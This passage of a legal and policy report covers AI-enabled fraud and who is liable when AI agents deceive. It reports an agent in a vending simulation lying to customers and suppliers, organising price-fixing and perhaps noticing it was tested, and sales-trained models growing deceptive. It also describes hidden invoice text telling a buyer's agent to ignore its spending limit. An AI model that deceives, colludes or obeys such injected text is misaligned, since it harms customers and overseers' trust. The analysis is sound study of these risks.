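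Entrust, which sells identity checks, announced in late 2024 that somebody attempted a deepfake every five minutes. That is about 105,000 attempts a year, which could be a large or tiny share of the checks Entrust ran. Such counts also rise when a vendor signs new customers or improves its detector, and they exclude the deepfakes it missed.

### Whether AI persuades better than people do

Experiments can compare AI with human swindlers directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. Of those sent a generic phishing email, 12 per cent clicked a link. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient and for emails that an AI system had researched and written alone. With about 25 people in each group, the study could not have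 detected a modest difference between the two. The saving in labour was much clearer, since tailoring an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while checking and correcting an AI draft took under three.

Heiding and the news agency Reuters then tried AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California in 2025, and about 11 per cent clicked. This experiment included no human-written emails for comparison, and nobody lost money in either experiment.

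AI has done better in conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues had about two dozen people exchange messages for a week with human operators and AI agents, without telling them which was which. At the end, 46 per cent installed a harmless app when the AI asked them to, compared with 18 per cent when a human did. The sample is tiny, but a larger experiment had a similar result. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,242 Americans take part in a quiz with money at stake. When persuaders tried to mislead the quiz-takers, humans lowered their accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and AI lowered it by 15.1, although the humans earned bonuses for succeeding.

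AI seems to match experts at single messages and may beat ordinary people at longer exchanges, though the lies in these experiments were not new. All the experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are probably more persuasive.

Swindlers have adopted AI. Winters cites Columbia University research that found AI now writes half of all spam email. The researchers put the share at only 14 per cent for business email compromise in April 2025, perhaps because those messages are short and a swindler sends few of them.

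### Recognising cloned voices and faces

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played listeners short recordings of real people and of AI clones of their voices. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified clones as artificial about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

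AI-generated faces are at least as hard to detect. In *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people. Those with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31 per cent of the artificial faces. Five minutes of training raised the figure to 51 per cent. Winters cites a newspaper profile reporting that, by June 2026, Farid himself no longer trusted his eyes to spot fakes.

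Participants in these tests knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake, while a bookkeeper at work has no such warning. But she knows how her employer talks and can ring him back, which no listener in a laboratory could do. The results are therefore good evidence of whether people can tell real voices from fake ones by listening, but much weaker evidence of how many calls would end in a payment.

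This ability to pass as a particular person is the best candidate for a new kind of fraud. Mimics and forgers could always do it, but they were rare, and hardly any could imitate a stranger from a short recording. Even here, AI has made a rare skill widely available, but the caller is still telling the same lie about who they are.

### Agents told only to make money

An AI that deceived people without being told to would be a clearer change in kind. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers emails from simulated suppliers and customers. In the February 2026 version, Andon Labs told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance.

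Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Andon Labs found that the model had lied. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay, and it told suppliers that it bought only from them when it was also buying elsewhere. In a version with rival machines, it organised price-fixing.

No one had told the model to lie, but "whatever it takes" is close to the manager's order to get renewals "by whatever works", so the deception was not entirely uninstructed. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had detected it was in a simulation, and it might behave differently with real customers. The examples are striking, but they don't show the rate of deception, because we don't know how many refunds the model honestly paid for each one it withheld.

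El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to measuring a rate. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches for real products, using the choices of simulated customers as feedback. In one result, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. The experiment suggests that deception can increase without anyone's bad intent, because training on sales will reinforce exaggeration if customers sometimes reward it.

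These results matter most to the argument about a new offence because they concern conduct for which existing law may hold nobody responsible. They are also the furthest from actual fraud, since the customers were software. Neither experiment measured how often human salespeople on commission tell the same lies.

### The cost of a call

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes simulated telephone frauds that AI agents carried out against researchers playing trusting victims. The agents succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts, at an average cost of 75 cents per success, or roughly 27 cents per attempt. Paying a person the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to make a three-minute call costs about 36 cents, excluding rent and the idle time between calls.

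Real victims are warier, so suppose that one call in a thousand succeeds. Automated calls would then cost $270 per victim, and calls made by a person $363. The difference is trivial for a theft of $50,000 but matters for small thefts. A swindler who took $300 from each victim would make a profit with automated calls and a loss with human ones. OpenAI, which supplied the voice model, has since cut its prices. If automated calls cost a third of what they did in 2024, the swindler would break even at $90 per victim.

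On these figures, cheap calls should mainly add low-value frauds. The comparison is less informative about the biggest operations. According to the FBI, organised criminals in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment frauds with the forced labour of trafficking victims, who do not earn a minimum wage.

### Longer sentences or a better chance of being caught

A penalty enhancement for using AI would deter fraud only if swindlers respond to longer sentences. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a widely cited review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. Helland and Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) found that the threat of a long sentence did reduce crime, but modestly for so large an increase in punishment. Californians who faced 25 years to life for a third serious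 conviction had an arrest rate about 17 to 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not.

Most of this research concerns street crime. The nearest good evidence for fraud comes from tax. In an experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011), Danish taxpayers received letters warning of a possible audit. Recipients declared more income, and the effect was larger when the letter put the chance of an audit at 100 per cent rather than 50. The penalty for cheating was the same in both cases.

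A fraudster's chance of being caught is low. The specialist police unit that British banks fund has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, or about 50 a year, while UK Finance counted 4.06 million cases in 2025. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because other police forces also investigate fraud and one gang can cause thousands of cases. If a fraudster has a one in a thousand chance of going to prison for five years, doubling either the sentence or the chance would double the expected punishment, but the research suggests that doubling the chance would deter him more.

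A longer American sentence deters swindlers abroad even less. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026) reports that the FTC told Congress civil enforcement "will not always dissuade" foreigners willing to commit crimes against Americans. It also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, stressed at a Senate hearing how much of the robocall problem lies overseas.

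### What a legislator cannot learn from these numbers

None of these sources records how many AI frauds prosecutors could not charge under existing law, which a legislator would want to know when deciding whether AI needs its own offence. Complaints to the FBI are victims' accounts, without any finding about what happened or which statute covers it. Judging only by their names, the AI-labelled categories with the largest losses look like ordinary schemes to take money, which suggests that the wire fraud statute covers most of them.

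The figures also don't show how often AI agents deceive customers in real businesses. Someone who renews a software contract because an agent invented a deadline may never discover the lie, and if he does, he is more likely to complain to the company than to the FBI.

The FBI's report on 2026 should allow the first comparison between years, but that comparison will be hard to interpret. Complaints that mention AI will rise if fraudsters use it more, but also if victims hear more about it. A new AI offence would add to the publicity, so the figures could rise after Congress passed it even if the crime declined. The FBI could reduce this confusion by recording whether AI produced the deception, was only the bait, or deceived someone without being instructed to.

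## Prosecutions of AI-enabled fraud under existing law

Nobody counts the AI frauds that prosecutors could not charge, so the cases they did bring are the nearest substitute for that count. In *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions* (2024), Eichner, a former federal prosecutor, argued that Congress did not need to create a new crime for deepfakes, because a swindler who imitates a real person to get money commits both wire fraud and, by using that person's identity, aggravated identity theft. Eichner predicted that these two charges would work and advised prosecutors to bring both rather than charge money laundering or ordinary identity fraud.

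Early thefts involving imitated voices were hard to deal with for reasons unrelated to the wording of any statute. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company thought he recognised his German boss's voice on the phone and sent 220,000 euros to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He became suspicious only when the caller rang from an Austrian number to ask for a second payment, and the first was gone before anyone could recover it. A year later a branch manager in Hong Kong began transferring money for a supposed 35-million-dollar acquisition, after a call in his director's cloned voice and emails from a lawyer. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates believed that at least 17 people had taken part, and traced about $400,000 to two American bank accounts.

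### The Manhattan indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment describing a similar but larger fraud. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking more than $129 million from companies by imitating chief executives and lawyers. No jury has heard the allegations.

According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the men charged targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often starting with the accounting department. An employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who gave the payment instructions.

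The lawyer was also an impostor, so an employee who felt safer once an outside professional had confirmed the deal would still have been deceived. Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers, working from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that the script included lines to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

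Prosecutors have itemised six of the losses:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total | $31,943,796 |

That is about a quarter of the alleged 129 million dollars. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds. According to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026), the money passed through accounts in nine countries, from Portugal to China, before the group converted it to cryptocurrency.

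Each man faces seven counts: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two of aggravated identity theft, two of money laundering and one of conspiracy to launder money. The identity theft counts carry two years each and the others up to 20. Prosecutors charged one count of wire fraud for the whole scheme, though in principle they could have charged every interstate call separately.

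Most of the elements look easy to prove if the facts are as alleged. The lies were material, the object was money, and employees in several American states sent it by wire. If the executives and lawyers were real people, the identity theft counts also fit *Dubin*, because the central lie was about who was calling.

Intent will probably be the hardest element to prove, at least against the two alleged launderers. Someone who moves stolen money can be guilty of laundering if he knows it came from some crime, but to convict him of wire fraud as well, prosecutors must connect him to the plan to cheat the companies. They quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered over $400 million in three years, which is strong evidence that he knew the money came from crime but weaker evidence that he joined this scheme. This difficulty also explains why the indictment relies on money laundering charges,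 which Eichner considered second best for prosecuting the person who carries out the deception.

The defence could also argue that the wire fraud statute does not cover the theft from the British company, the largest of the six losses, if the calls and payments mostly bypassed the United States. The Manhattan court must follow the Second Circuit, which requires the American wire to be a core component of a foreign scheme. If the argument succeeded, the total loss would fall, but the case would still include the American thefts.

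The most damaging evidence prosecutors have described against Soall is a handwritten script. They have not publicly named the software that produced the voices, and the wire fraud charge does not require them to. If the offence included the use of AI as an element, they would have to prove that a voice on a live call, perhaps unrecorded, came from a program and not from a good mimic.

Prosecutors must first get the defendants to New York. Soall was arrested in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in Britain on 7 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Extradition requests for all three are pending. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which should not be difficult to show here, since the British Fraud Act plainly covers someone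 who poses as a chief executive to steal. But defendants can contest extradition for years on other grounds, such as health or prison conditions.

### Songs that nobody heard

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, was arrested after he put hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs on streaming services and had automated accounts play them billions of times. He collected a royalty for each play. Neumeister (2024) reported the original charges in *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI*.

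The 2024 indictment quotes a calculation that Smith emailed to himself in October 2017. He had 1,040 automated accounts, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per play, he would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

AI helped to hide the scheme. The Washington Times (2026) explains that streaming services would notice an abnormal number of plays of a single song. But 661,440 daily plays spread over 200,000 songs come to about three per song. No musician could record that many songs, so Smith needed software to make them. His main lie was about the audience, and using the same accounts to play human recordings would also have been fraud.

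If the case had gone to trial, Smith's lawyers might have disputed who was deceived and who lost money. The plays mostly deceived the software that counted them, and American wire fraud law, unlike the British Fraud Act, has no provision on lying to a machine. The services also paid musicians from a shared pool, so much of the loss fell on other artists, whom Smith had not lied to. Courts disagree about whether the person deceived must also be the person who loses property. Neither argument looks strong, because Smith also lied to people and the services themselves paid out the money. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a distributor flagged his plays as abuse in March 2018. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy".

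No court had to settle either question, because on 19 March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than 8 million dollars. Music Business Worldwide gives the maximum sentence as five years, the limit under the general federal conspiracy law. If prosecutors had insisted on the conspiracy section written for fraud, the maximum would have been 20 years. The Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) reports that Judge John Koeltl imposed the sentence on 6 October. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for closer to four years.

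The delay in this case came from detection, not the law. The wire fraud statute did not change between March 2018, when the distributor raised the alarm, and September 2024, when prosecutors announced the charges. During that time, the services kept paying a man who lived in the United States under his own name.

Prosecutors have also used the wire fraud statute against lies about AI. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with wire fraud and securities fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. An offence of using AI to defraud would not cover that allegation, because prosecutors alleged that Nate hardly used AI.

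### The New Hampshire robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would prevent them from voting later. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. He publicly admitted within about five weeks that he was behind the calls.

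Kramer had confessed, and nobody seriously disputed that the voice was cloned. State prosecutors charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025.

The difficulty was proving the elements of the offences. Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned. They added that Biden was not a declared candidate, since he had kept his name off the ballot, and that the recording never named him. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them, but proof that AI had made the voice would not have rebutted any of these arguments.

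Federal wire fraud was not an alternative charge, because Kramer was not trying to get money or property from the voters. Since *McNally*, cheating voters of a fair election has not been enough for that offence.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The calls had appeared to come from the phone of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The fine was for the false number, which would have been just as unlawful if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. The company that transmitted them settled with the FCC for $1 million. After his acquittal, Kramer said he would not pay his fine.

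### Finding the offender

The law was the obstacle in Kramer's case, where the offender was known. In the frauds for money, existing law was adequate, but the offenders were hard to identify or catch. Smith ran his accounts for years before he was charged, and the Manhattan defendants are still abroad.

American prosecutors can rarely make arrests like those in Spain without foreign help. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes an operation against cryptocurrency investment frauds that targeted Americans. The FBI, Dubai's police and China's Ministry of Public Security together closed at least nine scam centres. Dubai's police arrested 275 of the suspects, including three charged in San Diego. The FBI would still have depended on the Dubai police to enter the buildings if the centres had used AI for every message.

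AI agents could make it harder to find a suspect. The Manhattan indictment describes people who spoke to victims themselves, and Smith's accounts repeated a simple task. Neither case involved an agent that picked the victims and decided what to tell them. Investigators of such a fraud would have to trace the agent to the person who ordered it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the technical standards for connecting agents can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A swindler who rents an agent under a stolen name may leave a record of every message and still be hard to identify.

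Announced prosecutions are a poor sample of AI fraud. Prosecutors seldom explain publicly why they declined a case, and frauds with no known suspect usually produce no charge. Wire fraud charges do not have to mention AI, so court statistics cannot separate frauds that used a cloned voice from those that used an ordinary one. The known cases are mostly those in which a press office chose to publicize the use of AI. They are good evidence that existing law can cover large impersonation frauds and fake audiences. But if some AI frauds fall outside the statutes, they are the least likely to appear in a list of prosecutions.

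### What the president told prosecutors to pursue

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a direction to protect government systems from AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Section 4 of the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the attorney general to prioritise identity fraud (section 1028), hacking (section 1030) and wire fraud (section 1343), along with "all other applicable Federal criminal laws".

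The order's priority applies only to people who use AI to get into or damage a computer without authorisation, or who use AI during such a break-in to further another crime. It therefore doesn't cover the man in Ohio who phoned the bookkeeper. It would cover him if he had used the cloned voice to get her banking password and then logged in himself.

As described, the Manhattan scheme is also outside the priority, since the employees made the payments themselves. Prosecutors could still bring the case, and did, because an instruction to prioritise some crimes does not forbid them to pursue others. The order also does not create an offence, remove an element or increase a sentence, which only Congress could do.

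Section 4 expressly includes people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully and then use the data to commit a crime. This wording describes agents acting for a person, and it gives prosecutors no instruction about an agent that deceives a customer on its own.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

When Smith pleaded guilty in March, the US attorney in Manhattan said that he had made his songs "using artificial intelligence". On 29 September, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, Trump signed an order replacing that term. When the judge sentenced Smith in October, the attorney's successor said that he had exploited "super intelligence technology", though the technology in the case was the same. The department's November release on the Manhattan indictment also follows the order, describing a scheme to use "super intelligence ('SI')", while most news reports on the same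 charges call it AI.

The new term, "superintelligence", is misleading in both cases. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Software that imitates a chief executive's voice or produces background music does not fit that description. Giella also notes that some agencies still write "AI".

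For now, the order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" leaves existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The wire fraud and identity theft charges do not depend on that definition, because neither statute mentions AI under any name. If Congress used "super intelligence" in a fraud offence without defining it, a defendant could argue that the term's ordinary meaning excludes a voice-cloning program.

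## Who is liable when an AI agent deceives without being told to

In the AI fraud cases that American prosecutors have brought so far, they accuse a person of planning the deception. Some deceptions will have no human planner, since agents in experiments have lied while pursuing goals that did not mention lying. No American court seems to have decided a criminal case about such a deception, so any answer about liability has to start from doctrines that judges developed for people.

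The five invented cases below test those doctrines. In each, an AI agent gets a $50,000 payment by falsely stating that the owner of the customer's business has approved it. The cases differ mainly in what the people behind the agent knew.

| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| The ordered scam | A man tells his agent to phone bookkeepers and use this lie to collect payment for software that does not exist |
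| The profit goal | A dealer in real software tells his agent to get renewals "by whatever works". He expects it to lie but never tells it to |
| The ignored complaint | A software company gives its agent the lawful goal of renewing contracts. After a customer complains, the sales manager reads the transcripts, finds the lie in dozens of calls and leaves the agent running because renewals are up |
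| The unaware company | The same company sets the same goal, but nobody complains and nobody at the company finds out |
| The two agents | The customer has an AI purchasing agent instead of a bookkeeper. The company's agent tells it the lie, it pays, and no person reads the messages |

Most elements of wire fraud are easy to prove when the victim is a bookkeeper, even if the software the bookkeeper bought works. The harder elements are the scheme to defraud and the intent. Section 1343 punishes "whoever" devises such a scheme, and federal law defines "whoever" to include companies as well as individuals. The definition does not include software, so the prosecutor has to find a person or a company that meant to deceive.

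### Where intent gives out

The man who ordered the scam plainly intended to defraud. So did the dealer if he was counting on lies to bring in renewals, because lying was then part of his plan, even though he left the wording to the agent. If he only thought the agent might lie and did not care, he was reckless, which is probably not enough. Some appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of intent to defraud, but typically when the defendant made the statement himself, and the dealer never saw the agent's statement.

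*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026), which mostly concerns English law, suggests that a user who sets an agent to commit one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. It relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court rejected that case's rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intent. Because the dealer foresaw the lies and stood to profit, a jury could still infer that he intended them, but it would not have to.

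In the case of the ignored complaint, the sales manager did not plan the lie. But once he has read the transcripts, he knows how the agent is getting the money and keeps using the agent to get it. A jury could find that he adopted the scheme the day he read them, and a prosecutor could charge the calls made after that.

The sales manager's best defence is that he did nothing, because criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act. An English exception, *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), concerned a car owner who sat beside the driver and let her speed. Krook doubts that the exception fits an AI developer, who is not present when a customer uses the product. The sales manager is much more like the car owner, since he can stop the agent whenever he likes. His company also does more than fail to act, because it keeps paying for the calls and collecting the money.

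Nobody at the unaware company intended to deceive, so the company has not committed wire fraud unless some doctrine can supply the missing mental state.

### Acting through an innocent agent

Courts dealt with crimes committed through an intermediary long before computers. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case of the 1570s, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, who did not know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent.

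The American federal version is section 2(b) of Title 18 (*18 U.S.C. § 2. Principals*), under which anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if he had done it himself, provided the act would then be a federal offence. According to an official note in the U.S. Code (2011), this includes a person who causes an essential element of a crime through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". The word "instrumentality" is useful here because it covers software without any argument about whether a program can be innocent.

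*United States v. Ruffin* (1979) concerned a statute that punished only people connected with agencies receiving certain federal anti-poverty funds. The Second Circuit held that an outsider could be guilty if he caused an innocent insider to do what the statute prohibited. The guilty mind and the forbidden act could therefore come from different people.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent. That description fits a scam that someone orders an AI to carry out, though a prosecutor would hardly need section 2(b) in that case because section 1343 already covers a person who causes a transmission. The theory does not work against a company that is unaware of its agent's deception. Section 2(b) can attribute the agent's calls to the company, but somebody must still have wilfully caused the deception.

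Section 2(a), on aiding and abetting, is less useful against the person who runs the agent. The Congressional Research Service explains that the section requires two guilty parties, an offender and an accomplice. Software cannot be the guilty offender, so a person cannot be its accomplice.

Section 2(a) could apply to people who help a human swindler, including the developer of the swindler's AI agent. But an accomplice must know that the crime is under way and consciously contribute to it. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal sales, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they meant to help the dealers who broke the law. A developer is in a similar position if it knows only that some unidentified customers will commit fraud, but it is much more likely to be liable if it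 keeps serving an account that its staff have identified as a scam.

Krook describes AI agents that recruit workers through online job platforms and divide a crime into tasks that look harmless. In the ordered scam, the agent might pay a stranger to receive the $50,000 and forward it. The stranger is an innocent agent if she honestly believes she is processing a business payment, but not if she suspects theft and deliberately avoids asking.

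Swindlers who told an agent to deceive will presumably deny it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes an older version of this defence, in which people accused of computer crimes blamed malicious software. A British teenager charged with a cyberattack convinced a jury that such a program might have launched it from his computer and then erased itself. A swindler who used a commercial agent would have to explain any instructions the provider had kept. If he ran an open model on his own computer, he could delete them.

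### Refusing to find out

The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a person as knowing what he deliberately avoided learning. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car from Mexico with marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court later set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts also follow. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

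The dealer would meet this test if he expected lies and set the call transcripts to delete automatically. The unaware company would not, because its managers never suspected a lie. Failing to read transcripts because they are long and dull is carelessness, which the Court in *Global-Tech* expressly distinguished from willful blindness.

The law therefore gives companies a reason not to check what their agents say. A manager who reads the transcripts and finds the lie must stop the agent or risk prosecution, but one who never thinks to read them is safe. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes this incentive only for companies that already suspect something. If such a company's lawyer wrote a memo advising the sales team not to look, the memo would be strong evidence against them.

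### Software in the employee's place

If the unaware company had used a human salesman who told the same lie, both the salesman and the company would be guilty of wire fraud. Under a rule the Supreme Court approved in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

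The company's ignorance of an employee's crime is no defence, and instructions forbidding the conduct are usually no defence either. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels and other businesses in Portland, Oregon, set up an association to attract conventions. A hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to the association, although his superiors had told him not to take part in such a boycott. The Ninth Circuit upheld the hotel company's conviction.

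If a company replaces a salesman with software that deceives customers, the company probably escapes liability. The law attributes an employee's guilty mind to his employer, but software has no guilty mind to attribute. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't change this because, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, legal agency requires the consent of two legal persons.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed a solution in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He would hold a company liable for an algorithm's conduct, as it is for an employee's, if the company substantially controls the algorithm and seeks substantial benefits from it. The unaware company meets both conditions. The proposal is attractive for accidents and discrimination, where liability often depends only on what happened and whether somebody was careless. Fraud is harder because a court would also have to decide what it means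 for an algorithm to intend to defraud.

A prosecutor might instead try to prove the company's guilty mind by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to do this when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. At the software company, an engineer might know that the agent's only measure of success is renewals, and an accountant might notice that renewals have doubled. But combining those two facts does not show that anyone planned to cheat customers. In a civil case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government combine employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

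English law would be no harsher. It has traditionally held a company guilty only when its senior people were. Parliament's 2023 offence of failing to prevent fraud extends to fraud by junior staff, but it applies only if someone associated with the company has committed a fraud.

### Lying to a machine

The case of the two agents raises a further question because no person reads or hears the lie. Suppose first that the company's staff ordered it, so intent is not in doubt.

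A defendant could argue that fraud has always meant deceiving people. When vending machines were new, courts treated cheating them as theft. In *R v Hands* (1887), English judges held that men who used brass discs to get cigarettes from a machine had committed larceny. Under *Neder*, courts must read "defraud" in light of its settled meaning in 1872, so the argument is not frivolous. Unlike Britain, the United States has no federal statute that settles the question.

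The nearest American decision concerns Avraham Eisenberg. In October 2022 he drove up the price of a cryptocurrency token and used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated lending platform. A jury convicted him in 2024, but the trial judge overturned the verdict the next year and found no material misrepresentation. Eisenberg had argued that the platform was "permissionless and automatic", so nothing he represented to it could have influenced whether it lent (Beville and Rahill, 2025, *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud*).

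The decision is narrow. The law firm WeirFoulds stresses that the court did not declare everything that code permits to be lawful. The platform had no rules or instructions about borrowing that the defendant could have falsely claimed to follow. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the wire fraud conviction also failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The decision is one trial judge's ruling, and prosecutors have appealed it.

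Mango's software also differed from the purchasing agent, because it multiplied a quantity by a market price and did not use anything Eisenberg said. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* said Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine". The purchasing agent reads the sentence "your owner has approved this" and pays because of it. Materiality might even be easier to prove than with a person, because an expert could run the agent many times, with and without that sentence, and count how often it paid.

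Who was deceived is a harder question. The natural answer is the customer, who set up the purchasing agent to pay only approved bills and lost money because of the lie. Prosecutors made a similar argument against Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers accused of taking $25 million from traders who used automated programs to buy and sell cryptocurrency. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the brothers allegedly offered the programs bait transactions, then used a software flaw to change the order of the trades. The programs ended up holding assets they could not easily sell. The programs' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades had they known what would happen.

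The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* describes the jurors' task as deciding "who, if anyone, was defrauded". At a hearing in March 2026, the brothers' lawyers asked for an acquittal, arguing that proposing a transaction is not a promise about the order of trades. The prosecutor replied that nearly every step was a trick designed for those particular programs.

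This dispute matters for AI agents because they can be manipulated without a factual claim. For example, a seller could hide text on an invoice telling the buyer's AI agent to ignore its spending limit. The seller could argue that this text cannot be false because it is a command. A prosecutor would probably reply that passing off the document as an ordinary invoice was the deception, and might add a hacking charge.

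A spoken or written lie to a purchasing agent is the easier case. Courts would probably treat it as wire fraud if a person ordered it. But if nobody at the selling company knew about the lie, the prosecution fails for lack of intent, as it does when the victim is a bookkeeper.

### What the proposals would change

Krook thinks the gap in liability is large. He sets out five scenarios with four parties in each (the user, the AI agent, the developer and a hired worker) and finds the party clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. But five of those nine are the AI agent, which nobody expects to convict, so it is more useful to count the scenarios that leave no human liable. Apart from hired workers who know what they are doing, no human is liable when the agent acts on its own or when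 the user cannot be identified.

Krook rejects punishing the agent itself. A ban on one copy achieves little if the user can start another, and a ban on the whole model would affect everyone who uses it honestly.

He would instead make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under Britain's Animals Act 1971. Such a rule could cover the unaware company once it was common knowledge that AI sales agents sometimes lie. But the Animals Act makes keepers pay damages and does not make them criminals, which weakens the comparison. Common knowledge is also a crude basis for liability, because after enough news reports the rule would apply equally to a company that tested its agent for months and to one that did no testing.

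Krook's proposals for developers fit these cases less well. He suggests strict liability for risks to society, such as help with biological weapons, but a false claim about a software renewal is not a risk on that scale. He also discusses making it a crime to deliberately bypass an AI system's safety restrictions. That offence might apply to the ordered scam, but the scam is already a crime. He acknowledges that the offence could also burden people who bypass restrictions for research.

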